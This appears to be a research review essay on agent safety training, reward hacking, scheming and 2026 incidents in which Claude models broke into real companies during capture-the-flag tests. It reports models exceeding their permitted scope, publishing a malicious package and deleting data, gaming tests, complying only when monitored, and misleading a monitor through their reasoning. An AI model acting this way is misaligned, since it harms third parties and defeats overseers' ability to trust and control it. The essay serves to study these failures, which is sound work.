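In the 2025 preprint of *SafeAgent*, GPT-4o invented user requests and simulated the tools' replies. An agent worked on each request until another copy of GPT-4o judged its next action unsafe. The agent then revised that action in response to written criticism until the judge accepted it. The researchers fine-tuned four open models to take the corrected action in the same situation. Each hazardous situation took about a minute to generate and cost around ten cents.

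For the real task, three annotators collected 50 terminal commands, worked with real systems and identified 32 practical cases with a safety risk. The table shows how many of these cases each model handled safely.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12 of 32 | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9 of 32 | 19 of 32 |
| GLM-4 9B | 15 of 32 | 23 of 32 |

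The 28.91% is an average gain in percentage points, or about nine more cases handled safely per model. Every model improved, but each still acted unsafely in 9 to 13 of the 32 cases. With so few cases, a score of 20 out of 32 is compatible with a true rate of about 45% to 77%. All four models faced the same cases, so testing several models does not make the cases more representative. The average gain on the simulated tests was about 45 points, so some of the benefit may have been lost outside the simulator, although the terminal cases also differed in difficulty.

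We can also learn little from one terminal task about how the agents would handle a real bank account or inbox, especially because their simulated training included a terminal. Every case carried a risk, so an agent that refused everything would have had a perfect score. Zhou and colleagues checked for this in simulation and found that the agents completed more of the users' requests than before training, but there is no similar check for the terminal scores. The annotators used real systems to find the cases, but the agents' own commands may not have run on live machines.

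Zhou and colleagues also left two of their ten types of risk out of the training data. In simulation, the agents' safety on those two types still rose by 28%, to within 2 to 4 points of the level reached with the full training data. This suggests the agents learned more than a list of specific hazards. The terminal test is closer to deployment than anything in Shen's study, but it is best read as a small pilot.

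### Safety that survives more training in the same emulator

Even if restraint carries over to real tools, later training might remove it. Plaut (2026) tested this in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, using ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which a language model emulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but leave out something important. One asks the agent to raise a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without giving the new dose. Before Plaut's training, Qwen2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's records, but after safety training it asked the user.

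Plaut trained four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, first to prefer safe trajectories and then to prefer helpful ones, with the safety left out of the second score. To measure how much of the safety survived, Plaut compared these models with others that had only one kind of training:

$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

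Here $S$ is the average safety score. If safety training alone gave 2.5, helpfulness training alone gave 1.5, and safety training followed by helpfulness training gave 2.34, persistence would be 84%, the average Plaut found. When helpfulness training came first, only about 4% to 11% of the gain in helpfulness remained after safety training. Plaut cannot rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

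Plaut took some care to avoid inflated results by testing on different tasks from those used in training and never using the model that supplied the training scores to judge the tests. But the same model, Qwen3 8B, emulated the tools throughout. A test of transfer would put the same trained agent in a different environment, but this experiment varied the later training and kept the environment fixed. An agent could have learned to be careful only when replies have this emulator's style, and the experiment would not reveal it.

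ToolEmu also ends an episode when the agent gives its final answer, so an agent that asks for the missing dose gets the top safety score without ever having to deal with the reply. A real user might say "whatever is usual" or tell the agent to hurry. The agent would then have to decide again, with tools that can change a real patient's record.

The second stage also posed a limited threat to safety because Plaut trained the models with DPO on a fixed set of trajectories, so they couldn't search for new ways to earn reward. Shen's agents learned to break rules through that kind of search. Plaut's result therefore doesn't show that models would stay safe through reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards unsafe actions.

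### How a flawed test rewards cheating

A programming agent can earn its reward without solving the problem if it can change the automated tests that decide the reward, or write code that just returns the expected answers. This is called *reward hacking*, and it is common in current agents. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that agents sometimes do it even when told not to.

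*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measures cheating in a simple environment. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target, and can edit both its solution and the program that checks it. Passing the check earns the reward, but the researchers also recorded whether the arithmetic was right. They first fine-tuned several models on about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, including the roughly 1.2% that passed by cheating. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in over 96% of cases, while Llama 3.1 8B almost never did.

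The cheating spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among Qwen2.5-7B's solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 3% before this training to 38% after. For Qwen3-8B, it reached 17%. In the arithmetic task, Qwen2.5-7B had learned to alter the checking program, but on HumanEval the models cheated by copying expected answers into their code. They seem to have learned a general tendency to exploit tests.

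Penalizing cheating in the arithmetic task reduced Qwen2.5-7B's cheating rate on HumanEval from 38% to 15%. Even with the largest penalty, a cheat earned 0.25, compared with 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a failure, so a model that could not solve a problem still did better by cheating. Removing the cheating examples before fine-tuning worked better in the arithmetic task, where the cheating rate then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

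Researchers have also studied whether models that learn to cheat start to misbehave in ways unrelated to programming. OpenAI uses the term *reward-seeking* for a model that pursues what its grader rewards instead of what its designers intended. This tendency could carry over to any setting where the model thinks it is being graded. Shen cites Anthropic's *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026) as an example of a model learning to take harmful actions to get task reward.

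In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, and gave it hints about how to cheat. By the end of training, it cheated nearly every time. It also behaved worse in staged tests unrelated to programming, such as one in which it could frame a colleague for misconduct. Training on a repaired version of the environment did not have this effect, and neither did training on the flawed version with a prompt saying that cheating was acceptable there. The wider misbehaviour therefore seems to depend on how the model interprets its cheating, as well as on the cheating itself.

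Jose and Stastny tried to teach the same lesson in advance by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to describe reward hacking favourably, even when challenged, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that had not been trained on the documents. A model's answers about a rule can therefore be a poor guide to what it will learn from later training.

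It is unclear how common this wider misbehaviour is. When Golechha, Black and Bloom of Britain's AI Security Institute repeated Anthropic's earlier work on the subject with other models, they found low rates of misbehaviour on every test except the one about framing a colleague. Jose and Stastny studied only one model and gave it hints that most training environments would not contain.

### Do shortcuts spread further than restraint?

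Shortcuts are easier to teach than restraint. A developer can teach them by accident, by leaving a rule out of the score or keeping a few bad examples, whereas teaching restraint requires a checker that detects when the agent breaks a rule. The evidence is mixed on whether shortcuts also carry over to new settings more than restraint does.

In Shen's release tasks with changing evidence rules, restraint generalized somewhat further than shortcuts. Compared with the untrained model, safety training on resource limits reduced breaches by 22 percentage points, while task-only training increased them by 14. When the rules were combined, task-only training did no measurable harm. The software repair experiment showed the opposite pattern. Task-only training increased breaches in resource allocation by 11 points, and safety training made no difference.

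Shortcuts often failed to carry over to unfamiliar tasks. When Shen tested the task-only agent on a kind of reporting task left out of training, it broke a rule in 2 of 24 attempts. In another test, a task-only agent found a profitable violation in 1 of 24 attempts. Shen also reports suspected cheating in 68% of attempts at 25 games, up from 32% for the untrained model. But Shen chose those games as illustrations, so these rates can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. There are no matching figures for a safety-trained agent.

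Khalifa and colleagues' results suggest that shortcuts carry over slightly better than restraint, since the penalty undid about two thirds of the increase in cheating on HumanEval. Plaut's results favour restraint, which survived later training much better than helpfulness did. In Shen's study, the shortcuts mostly survived. The three studies used different training methods, and the second stage of Plaut's gave the models no chance to discover that unsafe actions earned reward.

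These results suggest that shortcuts are easier to teach than restraint and hard to remove once reinforcement learning has rewarded them. Developers therefore have good reason to fix the environment and filter the examples before training begins, even if doing so has drawbacks, rather than rely on a penalty later. The results don't support a general claim that shortcuts carry over from sandboxes more than restraint does.

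## Claude Mythos 5: real systems taken for a simulation

In 2026, a configuration mistake gave Anthropic records of models acting on real systems when they should have been in a sandbox. Sandbox studies rarely have such evidence. The models were being tested and had no users, so this was not ordinary deployment, but they did break into real companies.

### Four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents. Anthropic disclosed three of them on 30 July and the fourth, which it found in August, on 9 September. All four happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Irregular, an outside contractor, had built the test environment. Anthropic told each model in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but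 a misconfiguration had left the connection open. None of the prompts listed the systems the model was allowed to attack. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that block hacking in Anthropic's released products, but they had their normal safety training.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, probably all run by security firms that scan new packages. Mythos 5 then used credentials from one firm to enter that firm's live database.

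In four runs of the same exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It extracted user data and credentials, and in the most aggressive run it deleted a user's account. An internal research model, about as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It looked for the flag elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then recognised the company as real and stopped.

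In the incident disclosed in September, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command failed because of another misconfiguration. It tried to give up seven more times. Between these attempts, it took control of a third party's machine and read one person's private information. Anthropic has studied this incident less closely than the others.

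### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

Anthropic's July disclosure, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". On this account, the models believed the prompt and so mistook real systems for parts of the exercise. The main evidence was the models' written reasoning, in which Mythos 5 and the research model repeatedly called the internet simulated.

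Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was the correct year.

In September, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the incidents to two alignment problems as well as the configuration mistake. One is *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other is *recklessness*, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic still thinks that properly isolated environments would have prevented all four incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security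 Centre, attributes the common failure in this summer's incidents to a lack of monitoring. These explanations are compatible, because a sealed environment would have stopped the damage without changing what the models were willing to do.

The July account also gave the research model, the newest of the three, as a reason for some optimism, because it had stopped by itself. Anthropic later replayed the model's run from the point where it recognised the company, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the chance of stopping were the same and independent for every further ten actions, the model would have had an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions. If its decisions were closely correlated, it might never have stopped. Anthropic does not know which is more likely.

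Anthropic has agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigate independently with access to transcripts and staff. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. In October, it published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but that review relied only on the risk report and did not investigate the incidents.

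### Signs of reality and signs of permission

Anthropic used *resampling* to test whether the models' beliefs affected their behavior. The researchers went back to a point in a transcript, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue many times. They tested Mythos 5 just before it committed to the malicious package and Opus 4.7 around its attack on the real company.

| Model | What the researchers added | Replays in which the model went ahead |
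|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Clearer signs that the internet was real | about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record for a years-old business | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

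With the clearer signs, Mythos 5 noted that the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead as often as before. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real registry or a very complete simulation, and was "proceeding regardless". Only the plain statement stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated registry to upload to in 22% of replays.

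Opus 4.7 had identified the company as real throughout, so more evidence of this was unlikely to make a difference. It treated the company as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise network and had the right name. When the researchers paused the run and asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had authorised it, it always answered that its actions were not permitted. The notice refusing access greatly reduced the model's activity, and most of the remaining activity was reading. The model tried to change data, get around a login or scan the system in only 2% of replays.

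Both models would therefore hold back when told clearly enough, but the effect could fade quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it read was a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped in only 40% when it had taken three turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum.

### Did Mythos 5 believe its own explanation?

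Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such signs in only 1% of its actions, and described what it was seeing as simulated in 72%.

This comparison overstates the bias somewhat, because the copies had not read a prompt saying that there was no internet. An agent that had read it could reasonably ask for more evidence. Suppose the prompt makes an agent 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each sign it meets is twice as likely on the real internet. After $n$ independent signs, the odds that the internet is real are

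$$\frac{1}{99} \times 2^n,$$

which pass even after seven signs. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions, so the prompt can explain why it started out with the wrong belief but not why it kept it for so long.

After long deliberation, the research model concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. When Anthropic replayed the deliberation, the model called the internet simulated 75% of the time. A good enough replica would reproduce all the signs that the internet is real, so those signs are not independent evidence, and finding more of them does little to settle the question. The agent therefore has to consider what happens if it is wrong.

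Mythos 5 responded badly to the possibility that its target was real. In one exchange, the researchers asked for the probability of this, and it answered 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less. If solving the exercise earns 1 point and attacking a real company loses 100, the agent should stop whenever the probability is above about 1%. Even a sincere belief that it was in a simulation would not have justified much of what it did. Across similar exchanges in which Mythos 5 admitted some chance of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time.

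There is some reason to doubt that Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Soon after it committed to the malicious package, it acknowledged a possible real-world effect in up to 88% of answers to follow-up questions. By the time it published the package, the share was close to zero, so its doubts were strongest around the time it made the decision. It also admitted possible harm twice as often when the researchers described its answer as a private note (27% against 13%). Tools that translate the model's internal activity into words sometimes indicated that the internet was real while the model was writing the opposite. Anthropic treats this last result as weak evidence because the tools can produce false explanations.

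The explanation was persuasive enough to mislead an AI monitor designed to review transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. In Anthropic's test, the monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it saw only the prompts, actions and results.

### Saying that an attack is harmful, then carrying it out

Mythos 5 behaved similarly in a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had given the model internet access on purpose. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

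Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run at the institute with simulated tools. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its earlier work with a summary to free up context. The researchers edited that summary, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Once they had added about four, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. Even with all 16, it attacked in every replay. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

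The finding seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a single clear statement stopped Mythos 5. Where the information was placed may explain the difference. Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, while the institute put its additions in a long summary that also contained statements that contradicted them. The fading effect of Anthropic's scope reminder suggests that position strongly affects this model's behavior.

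Five other models, including GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. The robot studies found the same gap between how models answer questions about a hazard and how they act near one. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They could not test this because they did not know how Anthropic had trained the model.

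### An excuse that was true in training

Anthropic examined Mythos 5's training and found a milder version of the same reasoning. In about one in 4,000 RL episodes, the model acted recklessly or dishonestly and excused this by saying that the setting was simulated. In most of these episodes, it was operating a website or application through its graphical interface. Some of the tasks were faulty and couldn't be solved as intended, and the model tried to finish them by inventing data, guessing passwords or bypassing logins. In one case, it had to buy a ticket but had no card of its own. It recognised that using a colleague's card without permission might be financial misuse, but used it anyway, reasoning that it was in a sandbox.

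The excuse was accurate in these episodes, since the websites were imitations and no colleague lost money. Anthropic suggests that because so much of the training takes place in simulations, its models "may be biased towards concluding they are in one whenever they are uncertain".

This is plausible because a model that assumes every website is fake will be right in nearly every training episode. Those episodes wouldn't teach it to tell a real company from an imitation, since they contain no real ones. The assumption would be harmless if the model behaved the same way in simulated and real settings, but it becomes dangerous when the model also learns that ordinary limits don't apply in a simulation. Penalising careless acts in simulated episodes could weaken that belief about limits, even if the model still assumed every website was fake.

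But several findings count against training as the source. If RL had rewarded the excuse, it should have become more common, but in the affected kinds of task its rate fell from 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. Opus 5 used the excuse more often than Mythos 5 late in training, in 0.21% of such episodes, yet it later behaved much better in simulated versions of the incidents. Biased reasoning of all kinds also fell, from 3.4% of Mythos 5's episodes early in training to 2.0% late in training. The most common kind, at 42% of flagged cases, was an argument that the tests wouldn't check for a violation. Arguments that the situation wasn't real made up only 0.5% of flagged cases.

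The falling rates do not show whether the model became less likely to treat its surroundings as fake, because Anthropic counted only episodes in which it did something undesirable and gave that excuse. The count would have missed episodes in which the model treated its surroundings as fake without saying so while doing an ordinary task, however often training confirmed the assumption. Anthropic found no single root cause.

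The other incidents show that models can be just as careless without inferring that they are in a simulation. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning steps, and it never questioned whether it had permission. Opus 4.7 said that its target was real. The models shared the assumption that whatever they could reach belonged to the task, which is true in a well-sealed training sandbox.

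### The training environments that Anthropic left out

Another experiment gives more direct evidence about training. Anthropic had built a few *alignment environments*, RL tasks that teach a model where to stop. For example, the researchers would make an ordinary task impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, then reward the model only if it accepted failure and didn't try to get around the obstacle.

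Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic trained one version with these environments and one without. It doubted their quality and had some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. The version without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving the environments out was a mistake, and no longer thinks they were a major cause of laziness.

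In a later comparison, the researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from the middle of its RL training and continued training it on a wider set of alignment environments. They scored it for biased reasoning in 12 simulated scenarios, from 1 (best) to 10.

| Version of Mythos 5 | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Midway through RL | 5.2 | 6 |
| Continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |
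| Released model | 4.1 | 4 |

The score improved in both branches, and by about twice as much in the one with the extra alignment environments. This is the best evidence in the investigation that a change in training could have reduced the problem. It is also evidence against blaming simulated training in general, because the alignment environments were simulated too. They differed from the faulty website tasks in what they rewarded when a task was impossible.

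The experiment is limited because Anthropic compared only two training runs, and runs vary. The released version had also been trained with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, so the missing environments may not be the only difference between the two models. The scenarios were simulated and similar in subject to the incidents, so the scores do not show how the retrained model would treat a real company. Anthropic also suspects that reward hacking in flawed environments contributed, so the missing environments may be only part of the explanation.

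### Testing newer models in a simulation

To test its newer models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting a malicious package or deceiving a person, in 82% of 150 runs. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 were 31% and 33%. An AI auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in use.

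The replications are also hard to interpret because the model was right to conclude that its surroundings were fake, whereas during the incidents such conclusions were false. The model had concluded this in some form in every harmful run. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs it treated everything as simulated, and in the rest it accepted that the infrastructure was real but took the people or companies for bots or actors. A model that can tell a simulation from reality, and attacks only in simulations, would get the same score as a model that calls everything a simulation whenever this is convenient. Only the second would attack a real company. The danger comes from how often a model mistakes reality for a simulation, which the replications don't measure.

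Recordings of the real incidents partly avoid this problem, because the outputs in them came from real systems. Anthropic had newer models take over at the points where the original models went wrong. Mythos 5.1 declined to proceed on the next turn in roughly 75% to 85% of cases, depending on the incident. Opus 5 always declined when it took over from Mythos 5, but almost never when it took over from the research model. When asked whether the systems in those two incidents were real, Mythos 5.1 said yes about 65% of the time for one and 79% for the other, while Mythos 5 said yes at most about 22% of the time. This suggests real improvement, at least in Mythos 5.1, but the test covered only one turn and each model was continuing another model's work.

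Järviniemi and colleagues ran a larger simulated test with 100 scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. The rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are far below those Anthropic found, partly because Anthropic also counted lesser steps such as faking an identity.

The newer Claude models did better than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the exercise was a test of their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. A model that suspects a simulation may behave worse than it would in reality, but it may behave better if it suspects an alignment test, and it can suspect both in the same run. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra said that its tool results were fabricated.

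Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model says its surroundings are simulated. This is sensible, since the same statement accompanied attacks on real companies in the incidents. But evaluators can't use the recommendation to work out how far to discount misconduct rates.

### When every scored episode is monitored

A model's behaviour can also depend on whether it thinks someone is watching. A *scheming* model complies when it believes it is under oversight and otherwise pursues its own goals. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski et al., 2026) tested whether RL can strengthen this dependence without rewarding it.

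The researchers first trained Kimi K2.6, an open model, on about 11,300 synthetic documents and 718 example episodes. This material taught it to maximise help to all users over time, to treat rules as means to an end, to weigh risks without undue caution, and to understand how monitoring works. None of the material showed a model behaving differently when watched.

They then used RL in three workplace settings, each with a company rule that made the model less helpful. In the sales setting, the model had to recommend an expensive plan to customers who needed only the free one. A file told the model whether anyone was monitoring the session, and a policy document warned that breaking the rule could lead the company to halt its deployment. The researchers measured

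$$\text{oversight flip} = c_{\text{monitored}} - c_{\text{unmonitored}},$$

where $c$ is the share of episodes in which the model followed the rule. Every training episode was monitored, so the reward depended only on the first term. A model that always complied and one that complied only when watched would earn exactly the same.

| Setting and rule | Flip before RL | Flip after RL |
|---|---|---|
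| Sales: recommend the expensive plan | 10 points | 95 points |
| Programming: skip the error checks for free users | 1 point | 61 points |
| Questions: withhold answers on sensitive topics | 18 points | 43 points |

These are averages over four training runs, and results varied widely between runs. After RL, the model's reasoning in monitored episodes almost always linked compliance to oversight. The model reasoned that it would follow the rule because a halted deployment could not help future customers.

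RL alone did not create the pattern. After the same RL, a control model without the implanted traits showed no such behaviour in two settings and only some in the third, where it mostly seemed to be following policy. The researchers also chose the traits and the wording of each task with this outcome in mind. The result therefore shows that RL can amplify an existing tendency, but not how often ordinary training produces one.

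The habit carried over between all three settings, which were variations on one conflict. It did not extend to an outside test in which an agent could hide a recommendation for its own replacement. The agent misreported at a rate of 13% before RL and 4.5% to 11% after. The full effect replicated in Qwen3.8-27B but not in Nemotron models. Training lasted only 20 steps, and the flip had already begun to shrink in some runs, so longer training might have led to compliance everywhere.

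Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four incidents, and Mythos 5 behaved worse when it thought its surroundings were artificial. Unlike a habit of complying only when watched, which does not show up in monitored episodes, this kind of recklessness can show up in simulated training, where a developer who checks for it can penalise it.

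## OpenAI's replay of real conversations

Few researchers have records of deployment, but OpenAI has them for ChatGPT. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI has it answer messages that users sent to an older model, and counts how often it misbehaves. After release, OpenAI makes the same count in the new model's real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how closely the two counts agree. This method, called Deployment Simulation, is the clearest attempt yet to check a substitute for deployment against deployment itself. But it tests a finished model, so it can't show which training episodes made the model behave as it does.

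### From an old conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw a random user message from recent ChatGPT conversations, cut the conversation off after that message, and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5 Thinking grades the reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, help with violent crime and lying about what a tool returned. To catch deception, the grader also reads the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. A separate automated audit searches the replies for misbehaviour not yet on the list.

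Suppose the new model $X$ misbehaves with probability $m_X(h)$ after a history $h$. Replay estimates

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim D_Y}\left[m_X(h)\right],$$

where $D_Y$ is the distribution of histories from conversations with the old model $Y$. The rate after release is the same average over $D_X$, the histories of $X$'s own conversations. The forecast can therefore go wrong if the histories differ, or if the model answers under different conditions in replay.

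Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. They used only conversations from users who let OpenAI learn from their data, and left out business accounts and chats with attached files.

The team registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. It then made the replay more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the revision could not have been fitted to them. Still, the published results use the revised forecasts, and those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are entirely retrospective.

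### How good the forecasts were

OpenAI's usual safety tests include difficult prompts taken from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues compared replay with these prompts on nine kinds of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases, the rate of disallowed content in deployment rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

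Replay looks better than the difficult prompts on every count, but the headline figures exaggerate its lead. They rest on only thirteen cases, of which four concern GPT-5.4. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremist content, where those prompts drew no violations from any of the models and so could not predict a change. Without the extremism cases, replay is right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. With the smaller changes included, replay is right in 20 of 27 and the difficult prompts in 16 of 27.

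Replay also predicts the rate itself. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. The table gives some of the results for GPT-5.4 as rates per 100,000 replies, ordered from the best forecast to the worst.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
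|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Forecasting that nothing will change takes much less work than replay. Replay was more accurate than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories, but no better on average. It was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues emphasise the large changes because they matter most to a decision about release. But a developer doesn't know in advance which categories those will be, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed. The better argument for replay is that it predicted almost exactly the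 tripling in the rate of lying about tools.

The same grader produced the forecasts and the real rates. If it missed half of all lies in both settings, the forecasts would look just as accurate. The results therefore show that replay can predict the rates the grader will measure, and how useful those predictions are depends on the grader's accuracy.

OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it still relies on staged tests for rare, severe failures.

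### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 sometimes opened its browser tool to do arithmetic and then behaved as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this *calculator hacking* and classes it as a form of reward hacking. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT conversations over the period they studied.

OpenAI's audit found the behaviour in replayed conversations, so it would have caught it before release if OpenAI had been running the audit then. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, so the replays brought it out without an example in the older conversations. A set of tests for known faults could easily have missed it. But the behaviour was fairly common, so finding it is little evidence that the audit would find a rarer one.

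The worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. From the replays, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.4 would almost never do it, but the real rate was 21 times as high. To find out why, they replayed GPT-5.4 in its own real conversations. The histories then matched deployment, so any remaining error had to come from the conditions in which the model answered. These conditions accounted for most of the largest errors, apparently including the one for calculator hacking.

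The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the model through different software than ChatGPT's users get, which they have since corrected. If so, a technical difference was enough to hide most of a bad behavior even when the conversations were real. Developers who build training episodes face the same risk, and they seldom have a deployment rate to check against.

### Answering in another model's conversation

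In replay, the new model continues a conversation in which an older model wrote all the earlier replies, so replay can miss failures that the new model's own earlier replies would lead to. Suppose the old model made a partial concession to a harmful request in 1% of conversations, and the new model would do so in 3%. Suppose the new model then gives full help in 10% of cases after a concession and in 0.01% otherwise. Replay would forecast full help in 0.11% of conversations, but the real rate would be 0.31%.

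Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.4's replies in its own conversations with its replies in GPT-5.2's, and found that the source of the conversation had a modest effect. Without the software problems, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

But these are averages over ordinary use, and the models were closely related. Under the persistent pressure that Salmani and Lewis applied, a model's own earlier replies may matter much more. Users could also make different requests of a new model with new tools, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results do not show that replay would still work after such a change. Even while the same model was in use, misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week than from one release to the next, although OpenAI's changes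 to the system prompt may explain some of that. The researchers now think it would have been better to take histories from the most recent conversations than from the long period they used.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

A replayed conversation should also be hard to recognise as a test. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- *Evaluation detection.* A separate copy of the model reads the whole record and judges whether it comes from real use or an evaluation.
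- *Stated awareness.* A monitor searches the chain of thought for signs that the model thinks someone is testing its alignment.
- *Metagaming.* A monitor looks for any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or overseen. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, for instance by wondering whether hidden checks will catch a shortcut.

| Source of the record | Evaluation detection | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
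|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Staged tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Staged tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

On all three measures, the results from replay were within a factor of 2.6 of those from real use, and where they differed, the model was less suspicious in replay. The staged alignment tests gave results up to about 1,500 times too high.

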